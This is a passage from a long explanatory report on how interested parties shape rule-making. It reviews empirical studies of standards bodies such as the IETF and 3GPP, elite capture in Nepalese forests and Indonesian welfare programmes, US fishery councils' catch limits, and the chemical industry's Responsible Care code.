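C is the commercial percentage, and S is 1 for a standard and 0 for a nonstandard. The coefficient β measures how delay changes with commercial participation for nonstandards, where there is nothing to fight over, and τ measures the additional change for standards. His main estimate of τ is 7.8 days per percentage point. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies an additional delay for standards of about 234 days, or nearly eight months.

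The eight months is the difference in the gap between standards and nonstandards, not the extra time the average standard took in a more commercial group. The estimate of β is −3.3, so a group with 30 more points of commercial participation finished its nonstandards about 99 days sooner and its standards about 135 days later, a gap 234 days wider. The full eight months counts as delay only if standards would otherwise have sped up as the nonstandards did.

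The result holds up reasonably well when Simcoe changes the method. Comparing only documents from the same working group lowers τ to 5.4 days, and looking at standards alone gives an effect of 4.2. Simcoe also worried that authors might move a controversial draft onto the easier track partway through. One draft went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before it came out as a nonstandard. To account for this, he used the words "must", "should" and "may" in each first version to infer which track the authors first intended. This raised the estimate to 12.3 days, though with a wide margin of error. The delay was longest in areas such as applications, where companies were inventing new products, and much shorter in the older routing protocols.

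This is good evidence that participants fight harder over a standard when money depends on it. It doesn't show that dominant firms win, because a .com address might belong to Cisco or to a start-up, and Simcoe measured how long decisions took, not whose design the group chose. Long arguments may even be reassuring, because immediate agreement is the worrying sign in Myatt's model of unequal rivals.

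The gap between standards and nonstandards was about five months wider when a draft had an academic or non-profit author. Simcoe suggests that such authors are less able or less willing to make concessions, since they usually work on one or two standards and have no patents to trade. Companies may also have been more willing to delay their proposals. The evidence for both explanations is weak, because the difference shrinks to three months and is no longer statistically significant when drafts are compared within the same working group.

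### Meetings before the meeting

The large firm in the robot example could drop its bad ideas because it learned in advance which ones would fail. In mobile telephony, companies get such information in industry consortia, smaller groups that meet outside the official standards body. Leiponen studied how consortia affect the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), founded in 1998 to write the specifications for a new generation of mobile networks. Some 3GPP members also belonged to dozens of consortia, where they could recruit allies, settle the main trade-offs and refine a proposal before other 3GPP members saw it.

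Her 2005 study compared firms at one point in time and found that those with dense connections to other members through outside groups had more influence inside 3GPP, even after she allowed for their size, patents, line of business and private alliances. She warned that such a comparison cannot establish cause, because influential companies may be invited to join more outside groups. She also found that most 3GPP members did not join its working groups to influence the result, and she thought they were probably there to learn. This fits Fiedler and colleagues' prediction that small firms may join without trying to shape anything.

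Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, tested whether connections cause influence by following firms over time and using two events that changed their connections, a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms. A merger gives a firm new contacts that it did not choose for the sake of a particular proposal. Participation in consortia increased firms' contributions to new specifications, and the contacts they made there helped them change specifications already under way. This is the best evidence here that connections bring influence rather than merely accompany it. It would be weaker if firms had arranged the merger because they expected to need those allies.

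Consortia also seem to affect what firms invent. Delcamp and Leiponen (2012), in *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, used the membership lists of 32 wireless consortia from 2000 to 2005. Firms that had met in a consortium were more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents essential to the new mobile standard.

This need not harm the public. A proposal that ten firms have already discussed may be better than one an engineer wrote alone, and it may save the committee months. But a small firm that cannot pay for a dozen memberships will see the proposal late, and the large firm's proposal will seem from the official records to have won on merit. Leiponen recommends that policymakers keep consortia open and make sure their fees do not shut out small firms.

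### Patents and the rules about them

Patents offer another way to compare the influence of merit and participation on standards. A patent is essential if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. In 2011 Rudi Bekkers, René Bongard and Alessandro Nuvolari compared patents that owners had declared essential to W-CDMA, a mobile radio technology, with similar patents that had not been declared essential. The owner's involvement in writing the standard predicted which patents were declared essential better than technical merit did, though merit also mattered. Researchers usually measure a patent's merit by how often later patents cite it.

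Owners decide which patents to declare, and a company with engineers on the committee knows better which ones to put forward. A link between taking part and declaring patents therefore does not show that taking part matters more than having a good invention. The engineers may also steer the standard towards inventions the company already has, or patent whatever the committee seems likely to adopt. Leiponen mentions preliminary work by Gandal and colleagues in which standards activity led to patenting rather than the reverse. If that is right, some of the advantage of taking part comes from learning early what the committee is likely to adopt.

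Technical merit can also be a poor guide to what users need. Leiponen describes how Qualcomm showed that its CDMA technology used the radio spectrum more efficiently than the design that Ericsson, Nokia and Motorola supported. Other equipment makers hesitated to adopt CDMA because one company controlled it and wanted licensing income. It had also reached the market late. An investigator who compared the designs only on efficiency might have mistaken a sensible fear of high fees for prejudice against an outsider.

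Standard-setting bodies' patent rules affect licence fees, and sponsors can choose among bodies. Chiao and colleagues tested the forum-shopping theory on a database of nearly 60 bodies, assembled from websites, records, surveys and interviews. Bodies that leaned towards sponsors asked them for fewer concessions, and this link was much stronger where sponsors had many bodies to choose from. Sponsor-friendly bodies were also more common in mature fields. Bodies that required only "reasonable" licences usually required disclosure of patents, but those that required free licences were less likely to. This makes sense, because a hidden patent does users little harm if its owner cannot charge for it.

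This study compares written rules at one moment, so it cannot show which came first, the lenient rules or the powerful sponsors. A body may have adopted lenient rules to attract those sponsors, or the sponsors may have joined and then voted for leniency, which looks much more like capture. The maturity of a field is also a rough proxy for the quality of a proposal, and a body with strict written rules may rarely enforce them.

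### Who gets the chair

The boiler case showed how much damage a chairman could do. More recently, US officials have worried that employees of Chinese companies such as Huawei hold leading positions in 3GPP and could favour their employers. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, asked whether people become working-group chairs because of who they are or whom they work for. They collected 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and IETF meetings, covering 43,209 people, along with details of each person's experience, patents and employers.

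Individual experience and expertise were the main predictors in both bodies. Working for one of the leading companies also improved a person's chances, but the effect was significant only at the IETF. This is surprising, because people at the IETF are supposed to take part as individuals, while those at 3GPP openly represent member companies. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that a balance between declared interests may protect merit better than asking people to set aside their employers' interests. They may be right, but two bodies are a small sample, and these two differ in many other ways. Their research centre has received money from Qualcomm and Intel, among others.

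Experience can itself reflect corporate influence, because somebody has to pay for people to attend meetings. Suppose a body picks its chairs by lottery from the 50 people who have attended at least thirty meetings. If large companies employ 40 of them, they will supply about 80% of the chairs, even though the draw ignores who employs each person. A researcher who controlled for experience would correctly find no favouritism in the appointments, but people from small firms would still rarely become chairs.

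Appointments matter only if members with different backgrounds behave differently. Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna studied this in 2013 at the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules and has few members, all with public careers. They related members' backgrounds to the reliability and relevance of the standards the board proposed. A standard is "reliable" if different accountants would arrive at the same number, and "relevant" if the number helps investors make decisions. Members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that were less reliable but more relevant, partly because they favoured valuing assets at current market prices instead of original cost.

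Suppose a bank bought a bond for $100 that would now sell for about $130. The original cost is easy to verify but out of date. The current value is more useful, but if such bonds rarely trade, the bank has some freedom in estimating it, and a higher estimate makes its profits look better. So the preference for current value could serve bankers, or it could be a reasonable opinion that people form by working in banking.

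Allen and Ramanna's results held when they repeated the analysis leaving out each person in turn. But they studied only a few dozen people, whose careers were not randomly assigned. They also relied on comment letters from the largest accounting firms, which have their own interests, to judge the proposals. The study shows that the choice of rule-makers probably affects the rules, but not that the rules became worse.

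### Asking the people involved

Surveys can provide information missing from records, such as when a firm first heard of a proposal. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and several European countries for their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*. European firms reported learning of proposals for ISO and IEC product standards earlier than American firms did, and influencing them more successfully. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how each country organises its own standards work. Most European countries have one national body that gathers views and represents everybody, while the United States has hundreds of competing organisations.

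American economic power can't explain that result, and accounting provides a useful check. In that field the United States had a single, well-organised standard-setter, much of continental Europe did not, and American firms had the advantage. Since the same country did badly in one field and well in the other, how it organises standard-setting is a more plausible explanation than its economic power. But these are firms' own reports of their influence. A company may blame the system when its poor proposal fails, and companies that care enough about standards to answer a long questionnaire may not be typical.

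Büthe later examined a dissertation, Alshadafan's *Governance and Inclusiveness of International Standard-Setting* (2023), that instead used two decades of data on countries' participation in the IEC, including their committee memberships, votes and leadership posts. Alshadafan found that earlier accounts gave too little weight to the strength of a country's electrical industry relative to the size of its economy. China now takes part as much as the most active members, and a few other emerging economies have growing roles. Traditional bargaining between the powerful has continued despite measures to open up the organisation.

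ISO's history suggests why widening participation is slow. *Resilience in Technical Standardization* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) describes how ISO set up a committee for developing countries in 1961 and added new classes of membership in 1964 and 1992, which let these countries follow the work without paying the full cost. But a country that only receives information has no more say in a draft than before. Participation figures for countries also don't show which firms were involved. If Germany votes for a standard, the record doesn't show whether a large manufacturer, a trade union or a consumer group persuaded the national committee.

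Surveys about capture itself face a further difficulty, because respondents' answers may reflect whether they got what they wanted. Susan Webb Yackee, who had earlier inferred business capture of rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation, studied this in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022). She gave interest groups the same definition of capture and asked them about 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Groups involved in the same rulemaking still disagreed about whether it had been captured, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say that it had.

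Yackee takes this as a sign of self-serving judgment and suggests that some groups may use the accusation to discredit rules they dislike. She may well be right, but the same pattern could appear even if every complaint were accurate. Suppose industry captures five of ten rulemakings and loses the other five to a patients' group. The patients' group correctly reports capture in the five it lost. Industry never reports any, because it believes it won those five on the merits or won't admit otherwise. Losers then report capture in five cases out of ten, and winners in none. Better evidence of self-serving judgment would be industry groups that lost and still said industry had captured the process, though some of them might also be right if a rival company had won.

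The study concerned a public agency, but standards bodies have winners and losers too. A complaint from a defeated participant is a reason to look at the drafts, and a winner's assurance that the process was fair deserves the same treatment. (The caution also applies to interviews with experts who write AI standards.)

### Separating merit from power

Better data will help with some of these problems. In *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, Baron and Gupta describe a database of 3GPP's members, meetings, chairs, contributions and votes. Gupta worked for Qualcomm, which has a large stake in how people judge the process. Baron and Gupta suggest that the rates at which 3GPP accepts different firms' proposals may help show how fair it is. But as the robot example showed, those rates can't settle the question unless researchers also know something about the proposals' quality.

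Independent engineers could test for favouritism by scoring every proposal, including the rejected ones, with the sponsors' names removed. In the robot example, they would detect it because half of the large firm's weak proposals were accepted, compared with a fifth of the small firms'. The engineers would need to agree on what counts as a sound proposal, which is harder for a safety standard than for a plug standard. They might also recognise a company's work without its name. In the narrow fields that Ramanna describes, there may be few qualified engineers who have never worked for one of the firms.

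Blind scoring would not detect self-selection, because the engineers doing the scoring would never see the 300 ideas that the large firm dropped. The IETF keeps a record of expired drafts, which helps a little. Ideas that a company abandons after a private conversation in a consortium usually leave no public trace, so researchers would have to ask for internal files or interview the engineers who came up with the ideas.

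Simcoe's comparison could be adapted to study whose proposals win as well as how long decisions take. If a large firm does better only because it has better engineers, it should have a similar advantage with every kind of document. Suppose it gets 60% of its proposed standards accepted, against 30% for small firms, but only 45% of its advisory documents, against 40%. Its advantage is 25 percentage points larger for standards, where the stakes are higher. General ability can't easily explain that difference, though the firm might have assigned its best people to the standards.

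Researchers can also study changes in power that are unrelated to the quality of proposals, as Leiponen did with the merger. For example, an engineer who moves from a small firm to a large one keeps the same skills. If engineers' success regularly jumps after such moves, something about the employer is responsible, though it could just as easily be a better laboratory as a more powerful name. Researchers can also study the effect of a new voting rule, provided that the committee did not adopt it because of the proposals being studied.

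A standards body could get a clearer answer by running an experiment. If it had money to send a consumer expert to only 20 of its 40 safety committees, it could choose the 20 by lottery. The two groups of committees would then start out alike on average, so the body could attribute any lasting difference in their drafts beyond chance to the experts. If the committees with an expert adopted stricter requirements, and independent tests showed that these prevented injuries at a reasonable cost, the body would have learned that the absence of consumer experts from its other committees mattered, though not whether any manufacturer had meant to keep them out.

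## Forests, fisheries and village programmes: studies of elite capture

In Indonesia, economists randomly chose which villages would invite everyone to the meeting that decided who received government cash, and which would invite only local leaders.

Villages, forests and fishing grounds have other advantages for studying capture. The people who use a forest often write its rules, much as manufacturers help to write the standards for their own products. Many such groups exist, so researchers can compare ones that differ in one important respect. They can also count the trees or fish afterwards, which gives a measure of the result that doesn't depend on who complains.

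Most of this research concerns elite capture, in which the locally powerful members of a collective arrangement take its benefits or gain control of it. The term is looser than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because researchers usually infer elite capture from who received what, without showing intent.

### Is a local body easier to capture?

An old argument in American politics, associated with James Madison, holds that the lower the level of government, the more easily powerful interests take it over. In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000) tested the logic of this claim with a model of elections in which two parties compete for votes. Informed voters judge the parties partly on their policies, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending. Some of the rich pay into a lobby, which funds the parties in return for favourable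 policies.

A party in this model gives each poor voter's welfare a weight equal to the share of poor voters who are informed. It gives each rich voter a weight of

r + c × m × G,

where r is the share of the rich who are informed, c is the share of the rich who pay into the lobby, m is the power of campaign money to win votes, and G is the party's chance of winning. Money is more powerful when more voters are uninformed.

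Suppose a district is 60% poor, 30% middle-income and 10% rich, and that 20%, 50% and 80% of these classes, respectively, are informed. Then 65% of all voters are uninformed, so m is 0.65. If half of the rich contribute and the party has an even chance of winning, each rich voter has a weight of 0.96 and each poor voter 0.20, a ratio of almost five to one. If 80% of every class were informed, m would fall to 0.20 and the weights would be 0.85 and 0.80. In the first case, the ratio would be four to one even without a lobby, so most of the gap comes from knowledge rather than money.

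The formula supports Madison in two situations. Local bodies are easier to capture if voters know less about local politics than national politics, perhaps because the press covers it less, or if the rich organise better in one town than across a country.

Other conditions can reverse the result. A lobby gains less by funding a party that may well lose, so unpredictable local elections offer some protection against capture. But if half the towns always vote for one party and half for the other, the lobby can safely back the favourite in each town, while the national contest remains close and the national government is harder to capture. National parties can also spend their money in the most unequal districts, where it sways the most voters. Assuming some diminishing returns, the national government ends up less captured than the most unequal districts but more captured than the most equal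 ones.

Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that theory cannot settle the question and that the answer depends on the place.

### Timber that never reached the accounts

Nepal's government handed many forests to local user groups under a policy that drew on experience in the Middle Hills. In *High value forests, hidden economies and elite capture*, Iversen, Chhetry and colleagues (2006) studied how the policy worked in the Terai, the southern plains. They argue that it overlooked how hard it would be to set up fair and effective groups there. Valuable forests and weak controls gave local elites the chance to siphon off benefits, and some of the timber revenue was hidden.

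An investigator could find unrecorded revenue by comparing a group's books with what buyers say they paid. In an invented example, the books record the sale of 1,000 cubic feet of timber at $2 a foot, for a total of $2,000, but the buyers say they paid $5 a foot. Whoever handled the sale has kept $3,000, although the books balance and every sale has a receipt. An investigator who read only the accounts would learn the formal rules but miss the rules-in-use. Even with honest books, the group could favour its richer members by selling timber cheaply to households that can afford to build.

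The condition of the forest would not reveal either practice. Fieldwork in two Terai districts in the early 2000s found that tree cover had improved inside the community forests, but that problems of access meant this had not necessarily helped the poor. Researchers who want to detect elite capture therefore have to measure who benefits from a forest as well as its condition.

Case studies from one region cannot show how common elite capture is or what would prevent it. *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes* (Persha and Andersson, 2014) compares forest groups in several countries to find out whether putting forests under local control raises the risk of elite capture, and whether links to outside organisations lower it.

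The effect of such links is hard to isolate because outside organisations choose where they work and may prefer villages that are already well run, which could explain part of any apparent benefit. Choosing the villages by lottery would deal with this problem, but researchers who compare existing groups can only adjust for the differences they have measured.

The kind of outside help may also matter. *Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India*, a doctoral thesis, combined close study of three local governments with seven years of data on 38. It concludes that elite capture declines when the state or another outsider deliberately directs its help to the poor, and when independent people or groups in the village keep challenging those in charge. On this account, an outside organisation that only works through the existing leaders should do little to reduce capture.

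*Decentralization and Deforestation* reached a similar conclusion about the forests themselves. It compared municipalities in Peru and Bolivia and found that local control had no clear effect on forest cover. Ties between local governments and other organisations, such as community groups, national agencies and charities, benefited forests more where control was local. The study measured the condition of forests, so it does not show who received the benefits.

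### Fishers who set their own quotas

The American fishery councils resemble standards bodies more closely. Congress created eight in 1976 to manage fishing in federal waters, which run from the outer edge of state waters to 200 nautical miles offshore. Each council writes plans and catch limits for its region, and the National Marine Fisheries Service, a federal agency, reviews them. The voting members are state fisheries officials, one federal official, and people the Secretary of Commerce appoints from state governors' lists.

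Most appointed members come from fishing. Okey (2003), in *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States*, found that between 1990 and 2001 commercial fishing interests held 49% of the appointed seats, recreational fishing 33%, and all other interests together 17%. Eagle, Newkirk and Thompson (2003), in *Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils*, found similar figures for 2002, and also found that more than 60% of appointed members had a direct financial interest in the fisheries they managed. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for ocean conservation, initiated and paid for their study.

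These members could nearly always vote. The law exempted them from the general federal rules on conflicts of interest, and they had to withdraw from a vote only if their share of the fishery exceeded 10%. A member with 8% of a fishery could therefore vote for a larger quota worth $10 million to the fleet and $800,000 to the member. When Eagle and colleagues asked for records of withdrawals since 1997, the fisheries service produced two, although members had taken part in thousands of decisions in that period.

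They also surveyed members of four councils, and more than half of the voting members replied. About a third of respondents had at some point thought it unfair for a colleague with a financial interest to vote. Others defended the practice because members with a stake know the most about the fishery, and because rivals are quick to expose each other's self-interest. The second defence has some force when fishers are dividing a catch, but much less when they all want a larger one.

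In the Gulf of Mexico king mackerel fishery, for example, government scientists recommended a quota for the 1992–93 season of around 5 million pounds and no more than 6.1 million. Recreational fishers customarily received 68% of the quota, so at 6.1 million pounds they would have had about 4.2 million, or 420,000 fish of ten pounds each. That came to 1.5 fish for each of the 280,000 expected fishing trips. Because the limit had to be a whole number, the council would have had to cut it from three fish to one.

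Many members wanted to allow at least two. The council raised the whole quota to 7.8 million pounds rather than take fish from the commercial fleet, so both sides gained. It later asked to reopen the commercial season off Florida's Atlantic coast because boats there had caught less than those on the Gulf coast. Fishers landed 9.8 million pounds in all, from a stock that was already on the government's overfished list. The federal official on the council voted against the quota as unlawful, but the service's own regional administrator approved it.

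Eagle and colleagues blame much of this on the councils deciding both how many fish the fleet may catch and who gets them. The easiest way to settle a dispute over shares is to raise the total. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be corrupt, since a member who only wanted to avoid conflict would have voted for the same quota.

The federal agency could reject the councils' decisions but rarely did. Between 1980 and 2000 it partly rejected 62 of about 860 plans and amendments, or 7%. Most of those rejections concerned a single measure in a plan with many, so the agency turned down only about one measure in 250. The low rate might mean that councils heeded its warnings before they voted, but the mackerel case suggests that they could also ignore them.

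### Does the number of seats explain the results?

Eagle and colleagues report the make-up of each council in 2002 and the condition of its major fish stocks. Overfishing here means catching fish faster than the rate that would produce the largest sustainable catch.

| Council | Appointed members from fishing | Major stocks of known status subject to overfishing |
|---|---|---|
| New England | 11 of 12 | 8 of 23 |
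| Gulf of Mexico | 10 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| South Atlantic | 6 of 7 | 9 of 18 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 11 of 13 | 4 of 11 |
| Caribbean | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Pacific | 6 of 8 | 1 of 37 |
| Western Pacific | 6 of 8 | None of known status |
| North Pacific | 5 of 7 | 0 of 44 |

The councils with the most fishing members had more overfishing, which fits the idea that who sits on a council affects how its stocks are fished. But eight councils are a small sample, and one appointment can change how they compare. If one seat on the North Pacific council had changed hands, its fishing share would have been 6 of 7, the same as the South Atlantic's, where half of the stocks were subject to overfishing. The regions' waters and fleets also differ in ways unrelated to the councils.

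The North Pacific council's rules may explain its record better than its membership does. It almost never set a catch limit above the scientists' advice, and it capped the total catch of bottom-dwelling fish in the Bering Sea even when scientists thought a larger catch would be safe. It required vessels longer than 60 feet to carry independent observers at the industry's expense. These practices may date from the council's first years, when foreign fleets caught most of the fish off Alaska. American fishers wanted strict limits then because the limits restricted foreigners and left more fish for later. Critics reply that several valuable crab stocks declined under the council's management and that it didn't know whether many of its major stocks were overfished.

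Another weakness of the official figures is that the councils write the definitions of "overfished" and "overfishing" that the government uses to judge them. A council could therefore improve its record by choosing a more lenient definition, just as a cigarette company could lower its reported tar levels by keeping a test machine that puffs gently.

### Binding the quota to the science

Congress amended the fisheries law in 2006 to put a binding cap on the catch that councils could allow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026), each council must set annual catch limits no higher than the level that its scientific committee or a peer review recommends. The council still decides how to divide the permitted catch. Under this rule, the Gulf council could not have settled its argument about mackerel by adding 1.7 million pounds to the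 total.

This is a useful before-and-after test because Congress kept the council system, and people from the fishing sectors still sit on the councils. In 2002, 66 of the 274 stocks with known status (24%) were subject to overfishing. New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018) gives 30 of 317 (9%), and NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* gives 23 of 372 (6%) at the end of 2024. The share of stocks that were overfished, meaning too few fish remained, fell from 36% in 2002 to 16% in 2024.

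Part of the fall could come from counting more stocks, since the government knew the status of 98 more in 2024 than in 2002. If all 98 had been healthy and nothing else had changed, the share subject to overfishing would have dropped from 24% to 18%. That would explain less than half of the decline, and the number of stocks subject to overfishing itself fell by almost two-thirds.

Other causes are harder to rule out. In 1996 Congress had already ordered councils to rebuild overfished stocks, within ten years in most cases, so some of the improvement might have come without the later amendment. No group of similar American fisheries was exempt from the new rule, so there is no comparison to show what would have happened without it. *By the Numbers*, from the campaign group NRDC, adds that the number of stocks subject to overfishing has changed relatively little in the last decade. That is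 consistent with a single rule change that had most of its effect early on, but also with many other explanations.

The timing and the mechanism still make the ceiling a plausible cause of at least part of the improvement. If so, a body full of interested members can make much better decisions when somebody else sets the upper limit. The test doesn't show that capture caused the earlier quotas, because scientists could also have restrained councils that were merely too optimistic.

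Action on conflicts of interest has been slower. In 2009 the GAO, Congress's investigative office, looked into alleged misconduct at the Western Pacific council. Its report, *Fisheries Management*, noted that public members remained exempt from the criminal law on conflicts as long as they followed the disclosure and withdrawal rules. NOAA Fisheries' *Financial Disclosure Statements* describes a 2020 regulation that clarified how to calculate a member's financial interest and who decides whether the member must withdraw. A draft procedure by NMFS (2021), the fisheries service, responded to an inspector general who wanted firmer reviews of disclosures and clearer criteria for identifying conflicts. Disclosure and withdrawal are still the main safeguards, and a government lawyer was due to brief members on them in September 2026, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Council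 Member Recusals* (2026).

Federal officials also still reject very few rules. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Fishery management councils are unaccountable and must be fixed by Congress* (2025) counts fewer than ten rejections among more than 5,000 rules. The foundation argues that the councils are unconstitutional, so it has an interest in making their supervision look weak. The figure is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the idea that closer federal review ended the overfishing, whereas the ceiling takes effect before the council votes.

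Fishers have continued to compete for shares of the catch within the overall limit. GAO reviewed how the South Atlantic and Gulf councils divide catches between commercial and recreational fishers, and recommended that the councils adopt documented procedures for reconsidering those shares so that people could see how they reached their decisions.

### A small loss in Indonesia

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, challenge the view that designers should keep powerful insiders away from decisions whenever they can, which the evidence so far might suggest. They studied four Indonesian programmes for poor households, which provided cash, cheap rice or free health insurance. They surveyed 3,998 households in 400 villages across three provinces about their spending, benefits and relationship to local leaders.

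The researchers found elite capture in three of the programmes. At the same level of consumption, holders of formal office and their relatives were 8 percentage points more likely than others to receive health insurance, 5 points more likely to receive temporary cash payments and 3 points more likely to receive cheap rice. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 or 7 points less likely to receive each of these benefits, so the elite did not all share the same interest.

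The experiment was carried out in the fourth programme. In half of the villages, officials chose recipients in the usual way, using a score based on each household's possessions and composition. In the rest, villagers met and ranked households from richest to poorest. Half of those meetings were open to everyone, and 59% of households came. For the other half, the neighbourhood head invited only five to eight local leaders, and 15% of households attended.

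Formal leaders and their relatives gained no advantage under any of these methods, and closing the meeting made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that this programme reached only about 12% of households, and a leader may be able to pass as middle-income but not as one of the poorest in the village. An earlier version of the paper by Alatas and colleagues (2013) reports that capture occurred when officials handed out the benefits, not when they drew up the lists, so a study of the lists alone would have missed it.

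A rough estimate of how much the capture hurt the poor multiplies three numbers: the elite's share of the population (15%), the elite's extra chance of a benefit relative to the average chance (8 percentage points out of 42, or 19%), and how much richer the elite is (9%). The product is 0.3%, which means that capture made the average recipient of health insurance only 0.3% richer than the average recipient would have been without it.

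They then made a fuller calculation that gives more weight to money received by poorer households. On a scale where 0 is no programme and 100 is every benefit going to the poorest households, removing capture by formal leaders would add about half a point on average. Running the official scoring better would add between 7 and 17 points, depending on the programme, mostly through more accurate data about households. They conclude that governments might do better to train local leaders than to exclude them.

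This is strong evidence about these programmes, but the small loss from capture depends on two features of them. Leaders were barely richer than their neighbours, so a benefit that went to the wrong family still went to a fairly poor one. If leaders had been three times as rich as everyone else, the same rough estimate would give nearly 6% instead of 0.3%. Each household could also take no more than its own ration of rice or its own insurance. A forest committee that sells valuable timber has no such limit, which may be why the Nepalese and Indonesian studies leave such different impressions.

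### From the commons to the committee room

The fishery ceiling is probably the most useful finding for standards bodies, because they could adopt it without expelling the industry. For the robot standard, a separate panel of injury researchers could set the longest acceptable stopping time. Manufacturers on the committee could choose any shorter time and decide how to test it, but they could not trade the limit away when negotiating other clauses. The panel would need its own evidence, because if it had only the manufacturers' graph of cracked gearboxes, it would just give their preferred figure more authority. Federal fisheries scientists prepare their own assessments of fish stocks, whereas the committees that set limits for workplace air often relied on letters from chemical companies.

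The forest studies suggest that paying for a consumer representative's travel may not be enough. The Indian thesis suggests looking for a representative who has independent backing and can keep objecting, and the Indonesian experiment gives reason not to assume that higher attendance changes the result. An open meeting cannot remove an advantage that insiders gain later, when they apply the rule, so inspectors of a robot standard would have to test machines on factory floors as well as read the clause.

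The comparison fails on incentives, because overfishing reduces fishers' own future catch, while manufacturers suffer no similar loss from a slow emergency stop. Yet some councils set quotas too high for their own long-term good. Eagle and colleagues explain this with research on shared resources, which finds that people hope gloomy forecasts are wrong and will risk a large future loss to avoid a small one now. If people take such risks with their own livelihoods, there is little reason to expect more caution when the risk is of injury to someone else's hands.

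The people at risk may also be outside the standards body. In an Indonesian village, a poor family that misses out on cheap rice lives near the official who received it and may learn what happened. A factory worker in another country has no seat on the robot committee and may never find out that it exists. Bardhan and Mookherjee's point about informed voters applies here in an extreme form, since people cannot punish anyone for a decision they don't know about, and most standards bodies don't let them vote.

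For the same reason, the small losses in Indonesia offer little reassurance about safety. A misdirected cash payment still benefits whoever receives it, so society loses only the difference between a poor family's need and a slightly richer family's. But in the earlier robot example, half of what the workers lost benefited nobody.

Standards bodies also lack an equivalent of fish stock assessments. Scientists were already assessing many of the stocks, so the government could see within a few years whether the new catch limits were working. Injuries from a slow emergency stop would be scattered across thousands of factories, and each might look like an isolated accident. Unless somebody collects the injury reports and links them to the clause, a standards body could adopt a ceiling like the councils' and never learn whether it was set at the right level.

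## Self-regulating industries: whether members behave better and who pays the checker

American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government every year since 1987. Researchers can therefore test what the chemical industry's voluntary code achieves, regardless of who wrote it, by checking whether companies that follow it cut pollution faster than those that do not.

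### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 58% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of the chemical industry. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no minimum cut in emissions. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

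The best-known test is *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), in which King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, based on the smallest spill that a company must report by law, so a pound of a highly toxic chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and used the gap between actual and predicted emissions to measure how well the firm ran the plant.

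The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that stayed out. That fits Olson's theory, since a company such as DuPont suffers more than a small one when the industry has a bad reputation. But members also tended to work in dirtier lines of business, and they polluted more than similar firms in the same line. King and Lenox suggest that some joined so that, after an accident, they could point to the code as evidence that they had taken care.

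Membership did not seem to make firms cleaner. From 1990, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members, after adjusting for size, starting emissions and several other characteristics.

Firms chose whether to join, so such adjustments may not be enough. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any difference that stays constant. In the data from 1990 onwards, members still improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This method relies only on firms that joined or left during those years, and there were few of them (membership rose from 130 to 160). The gap remained significant when King and Lenox included the years before the programme began. They were fairly confident that the programme had not made members improve faster than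 non-members, but much less sure that it had slowed them down.

Some doubts remain, partly because members may have measured their releases more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions in this period, and King and Lenox think the programme might have helped by turning public attention towards the non-members. King and Lenox measured only emissions, and Nash notes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that interviews at sixteen firms found more change in other areas, especially in how the firms dealt with their neighbours and supervised the companies that distributed their chemicals.

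Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed self-selection differently, using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. From data on 3,278 plants up to 2001, they estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. In another study, the same two researchers found that members had far fewer accidents. Both results could be right, because an explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, while a steady leak from one chimney may go unnoticed. Research on voluntary pollution programmes in general is just as divided, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe authors arguing "with equal conviction" that they work and that they do not.

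The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie defended the programme, saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates compulsory outside certification for all participants to 2005. King and Lenox's result therefore describes the programme's first years, when firms assessed their own compliance.

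### Throwing members out

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared Responsible Care with three other trade-association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, which Lenox and Nash think explains the difference. Their explanation is reasonable, but four programmes are too few to establish it.

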